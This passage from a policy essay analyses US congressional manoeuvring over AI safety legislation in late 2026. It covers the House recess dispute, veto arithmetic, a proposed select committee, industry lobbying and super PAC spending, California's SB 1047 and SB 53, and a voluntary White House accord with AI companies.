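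On 11 September, three days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Liccardo was gathering signatures for a letter to the speaker, Mike Johnson. He wanted the House to return at once and "remain in session until Congress advances meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards", Solender reported. Liccardo and his three co-signers pointed to bipartisan bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, but did not ask for a pause. The FRONTIER Act would require companies training the largest models to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review.

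The House had four working days left before the election. *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Cancel Recess Over AI Safety Concerns* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) reports that members were due in Washington from Monday to Thursday of the following week and then not until 9 November. House leaders had already cancelled two weeks of work in late September. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that 107 Democrats had signed the letter by 16 September. Johnson sent everyone home that day, which reduced the four working days to three.

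The House's decision to leave a day early may have had little to do with AI. Shutt points out in *House leaves for break without action on AI, affordability* that it also spared Republicans a Thursday vote on impeaching the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth.

Johnson's best reason for going home was that the Senate was not passing the bills the House had already sent it. According to RedState's *House Going Home* (2026), he said that sending more "almost feels like a pointless exercise" when members could be campaigning. But *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill that same week. Once the House had left, their bill could not become law before the election even if the Senate passed it.

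His other reasons were hard to reconcile. Johnson said that a House task force's 273-page report from December 2024 meant Congress would not be "caught flat-footed". Moments later, he said nobody in the room knew what a law should look like, because lawmakers were not inside the frontier labs. If lawmakers lacked information, the House could have spent its last week demanding it from the companies, but Johnson preferred to let them regulate themselves.

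Johnson had also told an interviewer that Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Sanders wanted something like that, but Liccardo asked for much less in his letter. If a speaker treats every safety bill as a moratorium, advocates will find it harder to gain anything by asking for less.

Three Republicans were among the ten House members who separately urged their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* quotes them as asking for action "as soon as practicable", which allowed Johnson to keep the break as scheduled. No Republicans signed the Democrats' demand that he cancel it.

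Even an enthusiastic speaker would have struggled to pass a major AI bill in four days. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had published a 269-page draft in June. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight committees, so they split it up. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules, went to a different committee and had not had a hearing. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

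The House already had a full schedule for December. Semafor's *House calendar crunch leaves unfinished business* (2026) lists the annual defence bill, surveillance powers and the farm bill among the work the House put off until after the election.

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at a British think tank, recommends preparing blueprints for regulation before an AI incident makes governments pay attention. This is sensible, but by September 2026 such an incident had happened, dozens of bills were waiting, and no leader in Congress was willing to schedule a vote seven weeks before an election.

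### What the new Congress can pass

The Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to replace Johnson as speaker, called in September for "decisive congressional action immediately" to slow things down (NEPM, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026).

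These are big majorities, but President Trump can veto a bill, and overriding that veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The figures in the table apply if every seat is filled, every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

| Step | House votes needed | Republicans needed | Senate votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill | 218 | 0 | 51 | 0 |
| End a filibuster (unlimited debate) | Does not apply | – | 60 | 4 |
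| Override a veto | 290 | Up to 31 | 67 | 11 |

Four Republican senators might support mandatory incident reports or audits, but eleven would probably not vote to pause frontier AI against the wishes of President Trump, who has promised to encourage superintelligence. So a pause needs either his signature or a much larger change in Republican opinion. Democrats also disagree among themselves, and many have never said whether they would support a pause.

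Congress can sometimes get around a veto threat by attaching a measure to a bill the president needs. For example, Johnson and Jeffries both support adding chip export limits to this year's defence bill, after a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. AI safety rules could be attached to a bill in the same way. But both leaders support the chip limits because they are aimed at China, whereas a pause would restrict American companies.

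Another option is to write a bill that Trump might like. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March legislative framework, which covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and public education about AI. A bill limited to those subjects would be easy for Trump to sign, but they have little to do with losing control of AI, so it would not address the researchers' main request.

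Trahan is moving in the other direction. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she is adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement to the FRONTIER Act. She would also weaken its preemption clause, which overrides state laws, so that stricter state rules survive. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The new version would do more to address the danger that worries Kokotajlo and Lifland, but losing its Republican author would make it harder to win the votes of the at least four Republican senators it needs.

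Preemption is the most valuable thing Congress can offer AI companies, because many of them want one federal rule in place of many state ones. Republican leaders in the House want a broad ban on state AI laws, but many Democrats and some Republicans oppose it. A deal is possible if Congress pairs preemption with strong federal rules. If the federal rules are weak, safety advocates would be better off with no deal, because California and New York have already passed their own laws.

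In September, NEPM reported that Democrats seemed ready to wait until January, when they expected to have more power. The election went as they expected, but if the warnings were right, waiting left less time to act. Three and a half months of Hinton's one-year estimate will have passed by the time the new Congress meets.

### The dispute over a select committee

Bill Foster and Ted Lieu want Jeffries to create a select committee on AI with the power to subpoena companies. AI touches so many subjects that no existing committee handles all of it, and one draft bill needed eight committees as a result. A single committee could hire technical staff and question OpenAI about a break-in without first settling whether Homeland Security or Commerce had jurisdiction.

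The plan's main opponents are other Democrats. LaCasse noted in September that members whose committees oversee AI seemed likely to resist it. After the election, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. They have waited years for these positions, and AI may be the most important subject they would handle.

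Jeffries had declined in October to rule the committee out. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a public position on the committee.

A select committee would also have limited power. House select committees usually investigate and recommend but can't send bills to the floor, so the existing committees, which guard their jurisdiction, would still write any law. For researchers who want a pause, the main benefit would be a permanent place to testify and a staff who understand them. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members from both parties, may provide some of this, though a caucus can't issue subpoenas.

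Jeffries has tried a compromise before. In December 2025 he set up a Democratic commission on AI that included Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on two committees that oversee the technology. One of its co-chairs, Josh Gottheimer, held shares worth up to tens of millions of dollars in technology giants that wanted to stop states regulating AI, according to Sludge's *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025).

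### Election money and lobbying

Technology companies' lobbying budgets are far larger than those safety groups had when they began approaching Congress. In federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Meta's total covers privacy, children's safety and other issues as well as AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are newer to Washington, had each spent well under $2 million the year before.

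Election spending is even larger. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman were among the backers who launched it in August 2025, and it reported raising $125 million by the end of the year. It says it supports a single national framework for AI and opposes a patchwork of state laws. Brockman gave as an individual, not on behalf of OpenAI. In November 2026 he co-wrote the essay proposing limits on superintelligence, so legislators have some reason to ask which laws he wants his money to support.

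Leading the Future's main opponent, Public First, also depends on an AI company. Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, former members of Congress from opposite parties, set up the network to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, according to Freedom Bunker's *House Intel Dropped From Jensen Huang Grilling* (2026). Anthropic says this money is for public education about AI policy and not for elections. Leading the Future raised about three times as much in its first few months, though the two totals are not directly comparable if Anthropic's description is right.

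Safety nonprofits have some large donors. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021, far more than Leading the Future has reported. But American law limits how much a charity can spend on lobbying and bars it from supporting candidates. A super PAC can spend all its money on attack advertisements, and candidates worried about losing are likely to notice those sooner than a research report.

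Freedom Bunker also repeats Kevin Bass's count, based on public filings, of donations to the three House chairmen who first summoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Bass found that 11 Anthropic employees had given them $134,250. When he included donations from company committees and hired lobbyists, he counted $143,750 from Anthropic's side and $22,000 from Nvidia's. Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling Nvidia's chips to China.

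The count is unverified and comes from a partisan site, and Bass chose three chairmen who were already investigating Nvidia. Two of them lead committees where hostility to China is normal, so they probably needed no encouragement. The count does show that people at a company known for its safety warnings also give money to politicians, which makes it harder to present the debate as a contest between rich companies and poor researchers.

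In November, more than 50 advocacy groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to choose committee chairs who refuse money from industry-backed political committees such as Leading the Future, according to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. Carson is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the organisers. He also leads a group that has accepted $40 million from Anthropic, so a chair who took the demand seriously would have to refuse that group's money too.

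Money can also make politicians cautious without anyone asking for a favour. A member of Jeffries' staff built an AI tool that suggested political messages. After Coxon resigned, it generated advice to seek hearings instead of a bill, and to avoid echoing Coxon because Anthropic gave money to Democrats. Mesa (2026) reports in *Democrats' AI Dilemma* that Jeffries' office said he did not know about the tool and never used its material. The tool's advice is therefore not evidence of his motives, though a human adviser could easily have reasoned the same way.

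### The companies' own briefings

Unlike campaign groups, AI companies can tell committees about models that nobody outside the companies has seen. While Anthropic was holding back its Mythos model, the company and OpenAI gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that OpenAI briefed several other committees and the White House within about a week, and that Anthropic gives such briefings regularly.

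Congress would know less if staff refused these meetings, but staff are learning about a product's dangers from the company selling it, with no independent researcher present to disagree. ControlAI can explain why superintelligence might be uncontrollable but can't report how unreleased models behave. Evaluators such as METR could help if Congress gave them the right to see the models and to brief lawmakers without the company's permission.

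Companies sometimes use their access to ask for regulation. On 9 September, OpenAI emailed congressional offices asking them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to a Punchbowl News report that LaCasse cites. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, also wrote that OpenAI would support global standards even if they slowed the improvement of models. OpenAI did not specify in the request which law it would accept, and a company that asks for federal legislation may care most about overriding state laws.

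### What happened to a modest request in California

People who advised against asking for a pause often argued that a smaller request would meet less resistance. California's Senate Bill 1047 tested that argument in 2024. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote the bill with support from the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety.

SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Its compute threshold was ten times the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, and few if any models had reached it when Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm, hire an outside auditor and keep the ability to shut the model down, but it would not have required them to stop training. The state could have sued a company whose model caused mass deaths or at least $500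 million in damage.

OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it anyway, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress, including Lofgren. Critics warned that it would drive companies out of the state and make developers of open models liable for what others did with them. The bill threatened prison only for people who lied to the state in a sworn statement, but some critics claimed that programmers could be jailed for failing to predict a misuse. Wiener removed the prison penalty that August, along with a proposed new agency.

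He made these changes partly at Anthropic's request, and Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Hinton, Bengio, Elon Musk and more than 100 employees of AI companies supported it. The legislature passed it by a wide margin, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

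Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. It makes large developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener had dropped the shutdown requirement and the liability for catastrophes, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. In 2026, Newsom also signed bills on independent assessment and a register of AI auditors. LaCasse notes that neither includes a kill switch.

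SB 1047 shows that even moderate requests can meet strong opposition. Companies spent heavily to stop the bill because it could have cost them a great deal in court, although it allowed them to train whatever they liked. A still more modest bill became law within a year, which supports the case for moderate requests. But to get it, California gave up the parts most likely to stop a dangerous model.

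Supporting even transparency rules can make a politician a target. When Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind a similar law called the RAISE Act, ran for Congress, the super PAC Leading the Future chose him as its first opponent. Its advertisements attacked his past work for the data company Palantir and hardly mentioned AI safety, which was presumably more popular with his voters. An ambitious legislator might conclude that backing a pause would be no riskier than requiring incident reports, but seems more likely to decide that it is safer to leave the subject alone.

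### Who pays the advisers

Many politicians also doubt that safety advocates are independent. In October 2023, Politico reported that a network linked to effective altruism had placed AI advisers across Washington. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI a leading threat to humanity. The nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of fellows who worked in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

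Critics thought these fellows would focus Congress on extinction risk and licensing rather than on problems such as discrimination. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI in its early years and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. A licensing system might protect both companies from competitors.

Horizon replied that it chose its fellows without direction from Open Philanthropy, and that the fellows worked for their host offices and held a range of opinions. Offices short of technical knowledge were also glad to have the fellows, as Wasil found when he offered free briefings. Two months later, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for another group of AI fellows in Congress through a scientific association.

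Neither arrangement proves that a fellow gave biased advice, but a donor can influence Congress without instructing anyone, by paying only for people who already share its worries. Legislators would have less reason to suspect either group if offices published who pays each fellow and hired more technical staff with public money.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, has made a version of this complaint against Anthropic. In October 2025, after Anthropic's Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building, Sacks responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to serve itself. Sacks also blamed the company for a frenzy of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

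Amodei answered that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company would gain nothing by harming them. He also pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million from its main requirements. This second point is a good reply about SB 53, but it doesn't apply to a licensing system without such an exemption.

Sacks had a point that companies sometimes welcome rules their competitors can't afford to follow, but he didn't show that the danger was invented. Hinton and Bengio gave similar warnings without an AI company to protect. His argument also applies to self-regulation, because an industry that persuades the government to let it police itself has captured its regulator just as much.

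### OpenAI's subpoenas

Relations between OpenAI and its nonprofit critics worsened in 2025, when OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven of them during Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's restructuring. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which had helped promote SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home while he was having dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill, including those with California legislators.

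OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position in the lawsuit, and that the company had reason to ask who was paying for it. Calvin said Musk had not funded Encode. The question was fair, since Musk owns a rival AI company and had once given money to the Future of Life Institute, which was also subpoenaed. But OpenAI could have asked about Musk's money without asking for messages about a state law. Even Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that this did not seem great.

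A company with hundreds of lawyers can issue a subpoena with little effort, but a nonprofit with a handful of staff may spend weeks answering it. This is also a problem for legislators, because researchers who expect a company to demand their messages will be less frank in the private briefings where many lawmakers first hear about the risk.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence", which the White House offered as an alternative to a law. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

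The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. None of its reported terms would make a company slow down, wait before using a new model or stop after failing a test, and none would let an official block a model. An auditor could find a serious danger and have nobody to tell except the company that hired it, whereas Alaga and Schuett's shared auditor could have made every developer stop.

Government secrecy adds to the doubts. In August, the White House shared the outline of an earlier voluntary security framework with a few technology companies but not with the public. LaCasse reports that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked to see it, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for its release. Outside researchers need to know what companies have promised in order to judge whether they are complying.

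The accord is still useful because it makes it hard for the six executives who signed it to tell Congress later that an outside audit is impossible or would ruin them. Two weeks earlier, Johnson had been asking executives to police themselves, and these six have now accepted outside audits in writing. A natural next step would be a bill that makes the same audits compulsory and sends the results to a regulator. It would probably attract more Republicans than a pause.

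On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. The accord was still voluntary in early December, when AP reported that the accord had left open the possibility of future regulation. Nat Purser, whose research institute wants audits for every frontier developer, saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress", though lawmakers had not yet settled on the main ideas for a bill.
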